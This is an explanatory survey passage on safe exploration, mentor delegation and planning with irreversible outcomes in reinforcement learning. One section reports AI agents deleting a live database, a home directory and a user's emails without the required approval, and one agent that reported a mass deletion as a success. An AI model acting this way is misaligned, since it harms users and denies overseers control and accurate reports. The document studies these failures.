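While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so no experience can change their relative weights. The agent continues to assign probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to any departure from $\pi$ leading to hell, so it expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from departing. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent is 91 percent sure that departing leads to hell and expects at most 0.09 from it. It will stick to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

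Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It can keep an agent predicting only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. Obedience is the best policy given the agent's beliefs, but it also prevents the agent from finding out that those beliefs are wrong.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes it. A rule could allow only languages into which ordinary programs can be translated with little added length, but the dogmatic language would satisfy it, since with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it adds only 4 bits to any program. The rule could also require a short translation in the other direction, but the result would still depend on which language counts as ordinary.

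The threat of zero reward forever doesn't work in every setting. It doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. In ergodic MDPs, no mistake is permanent, so a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead becomes optimal.

#### Exploration as a remedy

Like Rothschild's seller, a Bayesian agent may stop exploring even with a sensible prior. The standard remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also mentions, is to add exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment to which its prior gives some weight. Thompson sampling therefore overcomes dogmatism,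 but this result again uses the forgiving measure. To get sublinear regret, they have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which they call an unavoidable assumption.

In Heaven or Hell, the exploration that Thompson sampling adds only does harm. An agent with well-calibrated 90 percent confidence that $a$ is the right action goes to hell 10 percent of the time if it always takes $a$. With Thompson sampling, it takes $b$ 10 percent of the time, and the risk rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for weakly optimal agents also covers Thompson sampling. An agent can either keep a prior that it never tests or test everything and eventually make a fatal mistake.

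Kosoy concludes that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, but doesn't consider this a very strong assumption, because for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge. The hard part is giving that knowledge to the agent, either through a formal specification or by letting the agent consult a mentor as it learns. Kosoy prefers the mentor because human knowledge is often partly intuitive and difficult to formalise.

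## Learning with a mentor or a guaranteed way back

An agent that can't tell which of two actions leads to a trap could ask someone who knows. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning turns this idea into an algorithm with proven bounds. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to a mentor. If it delegates, the mentor's action takes effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

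### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes the environment and also the mentor's habits, meaning how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. Under every hypothesis, the mentor has to meet two conditions:

- The mentor never takes an action that risks a trap.
- In every state, the mentor takes some action that is best in the long run with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

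The mentor can otherwise be quite bad at the task. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that this policy recommends. If the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
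3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If it was following that hypothesis, it takes any action that passes the test in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

The test works because the mentor never risks a trap, so any action the mentor might take in the true environment is safe. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent can't enter a trap.

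Suppose the agent has three actions. One of $a$ and $b$ pays 1 and the other leads to a trap, while $c$ always pays 0.5. The mentor knows which action is good, but takes it only 20 percent of the time and takes $c$ otherwise. The agent picks the hypothesis that $a$ is good, but delegates because the mentor would never take $a$ under the other hypothesis. After five delegated steps on average, the mentor takes the good action, which rules out the wrong hypothesis. From then on, the agent takes the good action by itself and earns 1 per step. An agent that always delegated would average 0.6 per step, as the mentor does, and so would have linear regret.

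The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor is informative on average. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, it has only a limited amount to learn, and Kosoy shows that the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

A higher $\eta$ therefore means fewer questions, but it also raises the chance of dropping the true hypothesis, which can be as high as $\eta(N-1)$. An agent that has dropped the true hypothesis is no longer protected from traps.

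If the designer chooses $\eta$ and the length of the intervals to suit the discount factor $\gamma$, regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations, with high probability, as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With a discount factor of 0.9999, roughly 10,000 steps matter. Ignoring constants, which can be large, the agent loses 1,000 units and delegates 10 times. The regret bound also grows as $N^{3/2}$, so a list of hypotheses 100 times as long makes the bound more than 1,000 times as large.

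The method also depends on a mentor who never acts by accident. If every hypothesis gave the mentor a one-in-a-million chance of taking each action by accident, every action would pass the test in step 2, and the agent would never ask about anything. Kosoy's conditions exclude such hypotheses, but real surgeons and pilots sometimes make such mistakes.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's bounds apply only when there are finitely many states, whereas a real agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this restriction. They also allow a mentor who makes mistakes, because they measure the agent against the mentor rather than against the best possible policy.

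In their model, the payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

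Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The total regret must go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. This is much stricter than sublinear regret, because even a small added risk at each step compounds.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To apply them elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

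$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The action the mentor would take in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe in $x$ as the action the mentor would take in $x$.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations are points between 0 and 1, with $L = 1$, and the line is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen at random, is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section by asking in another. If it asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Its roughly 450,000 mistakes carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each,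 so it has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would certainly have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any agent that asks in a vanishing share of steps approaches 1.

This example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't dangerous. The exact condition uses the VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary patterns a class can reproduce. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It also asks the mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

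If $n$ numbers describe a situation, then over $T$ steps regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For $n = 1$ and a million steps, the added risk is 0.01 and the number of questions is 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee limits the agent's risk only relative to the mentor's. If the mentor has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, the agent's chance is guaranteed only to be at most slightly above 30 percent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

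### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Avoiding catastrophe may not be enough for an agent to achieve something. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. They redefined regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, minus the total the agent earns. If the agent enters a permanent low-reward state when the mentor would have reached a permanent high-reward one, regret therefore grows with every later step.

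The proof uses three reductions to turn an ordinary learner into a safe and effective one. The numbers below are for a million steps and one dimension, with constants and logarithms left out.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Start with a learner that hears the mentor's choice after every step and makes only a handful of mistakes. Now let it ask at random in about 32,000 of the million steps. It gets about 1/32 of the feedback and makes up to about 32 times as many mistakes.
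2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Before acting, the agent looks for a past situation within a distance of 0.001 in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If it finds none, it asks. This adds about 1,000 questions. Each remaining mistake now adds at most $0.001L$ to the risk, so 32 mistakes add about $0.03L$.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** The agent stays as it is. Because it never sees payoffs, the previous bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. One can therefore choose definitions that track where the agent is likely to end up, and show that it can't drift far from where the mentor would be. A deviation can cost at most the reward of all the steps, so the regret is at most $T+1$ times the bound from the second reduction, or about 32,000.

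In general, both regret and the number of questions grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

which is slower than $T$, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. In high dimensions, however, this takes extremely long.

| Numbers describing a situation ($n$) | Questions in a million steps | Steps until questions make up only 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 3 | 180,000 | $10^{16}$ |
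| 10 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |

Ten numbers would be a very crude description of a patient or a busy road. This exponent comes from having to cover a space of many dimensions with examples. The traps don't cause it, since Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which the agent can always recover. Plaut and colleagues think that starting the agent with a set of the mentor's past decisions could improve the bounds significantly.

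A more serious problem is that the agent may not notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only widths will wrongly treat the two cases as similar and won't ask the mentor. Their proof assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Even rare failures matter. If an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations and fails to recognise 1 percent of them, it will guess in ten. If each guess has a 10 percent chance of being fatal, the agent has only a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten.

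### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, offer an agent with a more modest aim. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching. At each step it does so with probability

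$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1}\,\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}$$

$G_{m,k}$ is the amount by which Mentee, $k$ steps ago, expected $m$ steps of mentoring to change its beliefs. $\eta$ now sets how readily Mentee asks. The formula includes stretches of every length because some facts show up only after a long series of actions. The terms with $k$ above zero help keep a stretch of mentoring going once it has begun. Since the fractions add up to 1, $\beta$ can't exceed 1.

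Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's in any computable environment, provided Mentee doesn't become more and more farsighted.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor. It also beat three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee in one respect, because the policies Mentee considered for the mentor included the mentor's actual policy.

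Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, if it has generalised badly. They discuss letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead. This interferes with the agent less and works better if the mentor recognises danger in time. But a mentor who avoids a complicated series of actions only because nobody does such things may not see the danger when an agent proposes it.

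Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter address the remaining risk in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set. Suppose models with 80 percent of the agent's belief predict that pulling an untried lever gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the rest predict no reward ever again. Leaving the lever alone gives 0.6 per step. An ordinary Bayesian agent pulls the lever because the expected reward is 0.8 per step. A pessimistic agent whose set must cover 95 percent of its belief has to include some of the bad models, so it leaves the lever alone. If the set had to cover only 75 percent, the agent could leave out the bad models and would pull the lever.

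A sufficiently pessimistic agent that consults a mentor avoids causing any unprecedented event of a given complexity, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Nobody has to define which events are bad. In the long run, the agent still performs at least as well as the mentor. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that have a precedent, and the agent is computationally tractable only when its class of models is very simple.

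### Exploring only where return is assured

A mentor may be unavailable, as when a rover on Mars has to wait for instructions from Earth. An alternative is to explore only as far as the agent can get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy $\pi_o$ for going out safe at level $\delta$ if some policy $\pi_r$ for returning satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{reaching home from } S_\tau \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

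Here $S_\tau$ is the state the agent is in when someone recalls it at a random time $\tau$. The average is taken over everything the agent is unsure of, including how the environment works.

The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other ending in a pit, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only an even chance of picking it.

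Averaging the possible environments into one model would also be a mistake. Suppose a door on the way back is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. In the average model, each push opens it half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing will almost certainly get through. In reality, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting through, because if the first push fails, every later push will too.

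Moldovan and Abbeel show that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They build a map on which the agent may be able to get home exactly when a given logical formula can be true. Checking whether such a formula can be true is a standard hard problem, and no known method is fast in every case.

They therefore use a stricter test that a computer can carry out quickly. It does use the average model, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty each time the agent relies on a step whose result it doesn't know. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per push. If $v$ is the resulting estimate of the chance of getting home, then

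$$v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,v$$

so $v = 0$. The true chance is one half, so the test is too cautious, but it never overstates the chance of return if the agent's beliefs are right.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so every deep crater was a trap. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain had fallen.

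| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. It did as badly when it used the average model without the penalty, even with a required safety level of 98 percent. The rover couldn't explore at all when it had to be certain of returning.

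The results come from a single area, and the rover that learned most was allowed up to a 30 percent chance of never getting home. The limit on this risk applies to each new plan separately, so the risk can compound over the whole journey.

#### Expanding a known safe area

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, make the computation easier by assuming that the agent knows where each move leads. What it doesn't know is a safety score for each state, which must stay above a threshold $h$. The agent starts from a few states known to be safe, and the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

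1. Use the measurements so far to find a value $l(s')$ that the score of each state $s'$ in the current safe area almost certainly exceeds. Mark a state $s$ as safe if, for some such $s'$ at distance $d(s,s')$,
$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$
2. Keep only those marked states that the agent can reach from the current safe area and can return from through other marked states.
3. Among the states where a measurement might enlarge the safe area, go to the one with the most uncertain score, by the shortest safe path, and measure there.

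Suppose the threshold is 0 and the score can fall by at most 1 per metre. If the score at some point is at least 3, then every point within 3 metres is safe. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set, the agent never visits an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

In a simulation of a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that didn't check whether it could get back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the safety score drove into a crater. A version that didn't look for measurements that could enlarge the safe area stayed safe but explored little.

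In this test, Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than their theorem requires. These settings are meant to provide safety in each round rather than over all rounds together. The researchers also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration.

Both methods can fail if the agent's model is wrong. If the score can actually fall by 2 per metre, a point 2 metres away that the agent marks as safe may have a score of −1, and the agent may find out only by going there. Moldovan and Abbeel's test accounts for the agent's uncertainty, but not for false beliefs the agent is certain of, such as that loose sand will bear the rover's weight.

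An agent that requires a guaranteed way back can never take an irreversible action, even when its model is correct and the action is good. In Heaven or Hell, it would refuse both actions, whereas a mentor who knew which one led to heaven could guide it there.

### Do AI agents ask before irreversible steps?

In several recent incidents, AI agents took destructive actions without asking first. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol misread a folder name and deleted a user's home directory. A third agent, OpenClaw, deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, and believes it lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history. The theorems above assume that the rule for asking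 never lapses. One remedy is to put the rule outside the model. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that decides whether to require approval based on how reversible an action is. In recorded runs, it would have held up the harmful action in all 29 cases where they could trace an attack to a particular action, compared with 18 for a guard that only distinguished reading from writing. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

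In tests, agents have also gone ahead when they should have paused, though the evidence is patchy. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation and reported it as a success. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to cancel a record when another also matched the request. In one condition, in 63 percent of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, it mentioned the other match only after the irreversible cancellation. Some agents made the opposite mistake and asked when nothing was unclear. People don't always agree on when an agent should ask. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged 156 proposed actions, some of which differed only in whether the agent could undo them. The majority wanted the agent to act in 69 cases and to ask for approval first in 71.

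## Planning when some irreversible loss cannot be excluded

An agent that already knows how its actions work doesn't need a mentor or any exploration, but it may still have no safe option. Every route up Mount Everest can kill a climber. A rule against any risk of irreversible loss would forbid the climb and wouldn't help someone already halfway up. The agent has to decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit.

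### Putting a price on a dead end

Planning researchers often model such tasks as stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops this assumption and distinguishes three classes of problem.

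**Avoidable dead ends.** In the first class, dead ends exist, but some policy reaches the goal with certainty from the known starting state. A dead end has infinite cost, so the planner looks for the lowest-cost policy that never risks reaching one. An algorithm that updates every state until the values settle will never finish, because its cost estimates for the dead ends keep growing. An algorithm that starts from the initial state and follows only the most promising actions can still work, because it stops choosing actions that risk a dead end as their estimated costs grow.

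In the second class, dead ends may be unavoidable, but each carries a finite penalty $D$. Suppose someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A scheduled flight is much cheaper, but a missed connection would mean missing the concert. The scheduled flight is the sensible choice because the loss would be only the price of the concert ticket.

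Charging $D$ only at the dead ends can give odd results. If $D$ is 100 and a state's only action costs 5 and reaches the goal 2 percent of the time, that state costs 5 + 0.98 × 100 = 103, which makes it worse than a state with no hope at all. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay the penalty and give up at any point. The lowest expected cost $J(s)$ from state $s$ then satisfies

$$J(s) = \min\Big\{D,\; \min_a\Big[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

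where $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$.

**An infinite penalty.** Everest belongs to the third class, where dead ends are unavoidable and no finite price is acceptable. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them. The planner instead finds the highest achievable probability $P^*(s)$ of reaching the goal. Among the policies that achieve it, the planner picks the one with the lowest expected cost in the runs that succeed. For this second stage, it replaces each transition probability with

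$$\frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

which is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the agent will eventually succeed. Dead ends drop out because $P^*$ is zero there, and an ordinary shortest path problem remains.

The finite and infinite penalties can lead to different policies. Suppose one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Under a finite penalty $D$, giving up costs $D$ and the risky action has an expected cost of $1 + D/2$. The agent should therefore give up immediately if $D$ is below 2, take the risky action if $D$ is between 2 and 4, and take the safe action if $D$ is above 4. At exactly 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, although the safe one reaches the goal twice as often. Under an infinite penalty, the agent should take the safe action.

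Kolobov and colleagues prove that, for every problem, the two criteria select the same policies once the penalty $D$ exceeds some finite value. That value can be very large. If the safer policy costs 2 more and reduces the chance of failure by one in a million, the criteria agree only when $D$ exceeds 2 million. If $D$ is lower, a planner with an infinite penalty accepts too much extra cost for a tiny reduction in risk, as does anyone who gives avoiding ruin absolute priority. On 21 benchmark problems, though, a penalty of 500 made the criteria agree, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. The researchers know of no principled way to choose $D$ in advance.

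A deadline also limits how much getting stuck can add to a plan's expected time. In an example from *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, the direct path to a goal takes 10 steps and crosses thin ice. Half the time, the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. The detour is faster on average whenever the episode lasts more than 30 steps. If the episode ended at step 25, crossing would average 17.5 steps, so a planner that minimises expected time would accept an even chance of never arriving to save 2.5 steps.

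### Other ways of limiting loss

A planner can cap the probability of failure instead of assigning a cost to it. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) minimises cost among policies whose failure probability stays within a chosen limit. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal quickly without hitting two obstacles or a wall. A policy with the lowest possible chance of failure usually took a longer route. Its successful runs cost 19.3 on average, and it crashed 9 times in 100,000 runs. With a 5 percent cap, the robot took a shorter, riskier path more often, which lowered the average cost to 16.1 but increased the number of crashes to 3,014.

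Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how bad a crash is, which a cap on the probability of crashing doesn't reflect. Otsubo also tried making the penalty for hitting the wall a hundred times as large. The robot then stopped hitting the wall, but only when the method counted penalties from failed runs as well as successful ones.

A cap can also make it best to choose at random. In the example with costs of 1 and 3, a 5 percent cap rules out always taking the risky action. But an agent that takes it one time in ten fails 5 percent of the time and has an average cost of 2.8, compared with 3 for always playing safe. Still, chance is a strange basis for deciding which rescue team takes the dangerous route.

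Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of a loss into account. It is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Suppose the ice breaks only 10 percent of the time. Crossing then takes 14 steps on average, which is better than the 20-step detour. But the worst quarter of crossings consists of all the falls and some successful crossings, and its average is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 50 + 0.15 \times 10}{0.25} = 26$$

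An agent that minimises this number should take the detour. With these path lengths, it should do so whenever the ice breaks more than about 6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an agent that minimises the ordinary average. Someone still has to decide what share of the outcomes to count as the worst, and which route the agent should take can depend entirely on that choice.

Caps and CVaR change how the planner ranks risks, while reserves and staged steps limit the harm a single error can do. Suppose an expedition has a 10 percent chance of a serious equipment failure on each of 20 days. If the first failure is fatal, the expedition has a 12 percent chance of surviving. If it carries spares for two failures, so that only the third is fatal, its chance rises to 68 percent. This assumes that failures are independent, and spares help less if the same cold that breaks the first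 stove also breaks the others.

Staging divides one large commitment into smaller ones. A company might install a software update on 1 percent of its machines, then 10 percent, and then all of them. Suppose a faulty update permanently destroys the data on every machine that receives it, and the company notices the fault 90 percent of the time before each further stage. A faulty update then destroys the data on an average of

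$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 100 = 2.8$$

percent of the machines, instead of all of them. Staging works here because the damage appears early and doesn't spread. It would do much less against a slow fault or a virus.

### Why a cap set at the start can recommend odd risks later

A cap on the average over all possible futures can permit recklessness in unlikely ones. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the example of a person who has a tiny chance of winning the lottery and wants to be broke no more than 30 percent of the time on average. Without a win, the person is broke 20 percent of the time, which is below the cap. If the chance of winning is one in a million, even certain poverty after a win would hardly change the average, so the best plan allows a winner to squander everything.

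The same kind of cap can also be too strict. In an example that Chong and colleagues take from the operations researcher Moshe Haviv, a system may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it enters a part of the environment where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it can choose between two options, and the more profitable one involves only 10 percent. But choosing that option would bring the average across the two branches to 15 percent, so the system must take the less profitable one because of the 20 percent branch, which it has already avoided.

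Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50 percent chance of containing rocks, which would do 10 units of damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5 units, and its sensor is right 80 percent of the time. Expected damage in A is 8 units if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The optimal plan sends the rover into A even when the sensor reports rocks, because the average over both reports is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which meets the cap. A planner that started afresh after that report, with the same cap, would choose B. Ho and colleagues call the optimal plan's behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

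CVaR has a similar problem. Suppose the agent has an even chance of finding a bridge that gets it to the goal in 5 steps, and otherwise arrives at ice that breaks 10 percent of the time. At the start, the worst-quarter average is 18 if the agent plans to cross the ice and 20 if it plans to take the detour, so it should plan to cross. Once it reaches the ice, the average for crossing is 26, so it should take the detour instead. Minimising the ordinary average doesn't cause such reversals, because possibilities that have been ruled out don't affect the comparison between those that remain.

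As a remedy, Ho and colleagues have the agent carry its remaining budget from step to step. The budget $d_0$ equals the cap at first and then changes by

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the action given the agent's beliefs. At every point, the expected cost of the rest of the plan must fit within what is left. The rover would therefore turn away from A after a report of rocks.

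In six test problems, the new planner never exceeded its remaining budget, while a standard planner for capped problems did so in 36 to 75 percent of runs. The new planner usually earned less reward, however. In a simplified version of the tunnels, it earned 10 and the standard planner earned 12. Recalculating the standard plan at every step earned only 6.1, because the rover started on a plan that it later abandoned.

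A running budget can also discourage an agent from learning about its own risk. Suppose a rover has a 4 percent chance of a hidden crack that will destroy it whatever it does, and the cap is 5 percent. If it inspects itself and finds the crack, its estimated risk rises to 100 percent, above the cap. The rule therefore forbids the inspection, even though inspecting doesn't make the rover less safe. Chong and colleagues argue that constraints should cover only what the agent can still control, which would avoid this problem.

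### Paying for information first

When the agent can't see the state, it can plan over belief states, as in the tiger problem. Ignorance isn't always costly, though. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate how much an agent loses by not knowing the state. For two actions, let $\delta$ be the difference between their costs in the true state. Given what the agent has observed, the expected loss is

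$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}|\delta| - |\mathbb{E}\,\delta|\big)$$

This is zero if the same action is best in every state the agent considers possible.

The *Contingency Planning* paper gives an example with two doors. Either door leads to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked, and each is equally likely to be the locked one. An agent that tries the locked door first needs 8 extra steps to use the other, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, so an agent that checks it first takes 12.

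The result follows from the formula, in which $\delta$ is either 8 or −8. If both doors are equally likely to be the locked one, not knowing which is locked adds 4 steps on average, while checking takes only 2. If the agent instead gives one door a probability $q$ of being locked, not knowing adds an average of 8 times the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. Checking is therefore worthwhile if $q$ is between 25 and 75 percent.

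Now suppose the wrong door leads to a pit that traps the agent until step 50. A mistake then adds 40 steps instead of 8, and checking is worthwhile if $q$ is between 5 and 95 percent.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves that being able to change plans reduces the expected time only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes what it should do next. For example, an agent that falls through ice learns how thin the ice was, but too late to use the information.

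Finding the best plan over belief states can be impossible in principle. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that when there is no deadline, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. They later extended the result to plans that must avoid certain states. A longer plan may always do better, and there is no general test for when to stop searching.

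With a deadline, a computer could in principle check every policy. But even with only two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 2 billion policies for five steps and $2^{1023}$ for ten. Discounting makes it possible to approximate the best value, because the planner can ignore rewards far enough in the future. But a planner that must keep the total chance of ruin below a limit has to consider the distant future too. Practical planners are therefore often not guaranteed to find an answer. The algorithm of Ho and colleagues may never finish, although any policy it produces when it finishes stays within the limit.

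### The mean trap and how to avoid it

A learned world model, which predicts the results of actions from past recordings, gives only averages if its training penalises squared errors. For the thin ice, the average is a state somewhere between having crossed and having fallen, which never occurs in reality. The *Contingency Planning* researchers call this the mean trap. Their theorem about two environments with the same averages also gives the size of the loss. If crossing takes $T$ steps, the episode lasts $L$ steps and the risky crossing fails with probability $p$, then

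$$G_1 + G_2 \ge \Big\lfloor \frac{p\,(L-T)}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the expected numbers of steps that the planner loses in the two environments, compared with the best policy, and the brackets mean rounding down.

With the numbers from the thin-ice example, the bound is 10. If the crossing is safe, taking the 20-step detour wastes 10 steps. If the crossing fails half the time, taking it wastes 10 steps on average. As in Heaven or Hell, the planner's expected losses in the two environments have the same sum however often it crosses. A longer search doesn't help, because the predictions don't contain the information the planner needs.

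The proposed planner, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), keeps the world model but evaluates plans differently. It generates eight possible futures for each plan, so that some can show a fall. It then estimates how many steps remain to the goal in each future and averages the estimates.

This estimate has to be asymmetric. Falling through the ice takes one step. If the estimated time back onto the ice were also one step, the triangle inequality would give

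$$d(\text{fallen}, \text{goal}) \le 1 + d(\text{ice}, \text{goal})$$

and a permanent fall would look like a one-step delay. CoLaP learns the times from recordings. Training pushes up the estimated time between randomly chosen frames, but keeps it to about 1 between consecutive frames. Recordings show agents falling but never climbing out. Nothing therefore holds down the estimated time for getting out, and it rises to about 50 steps. In this way, CoLaP learns a measure of lost reversibility without anyone labelling the failures.

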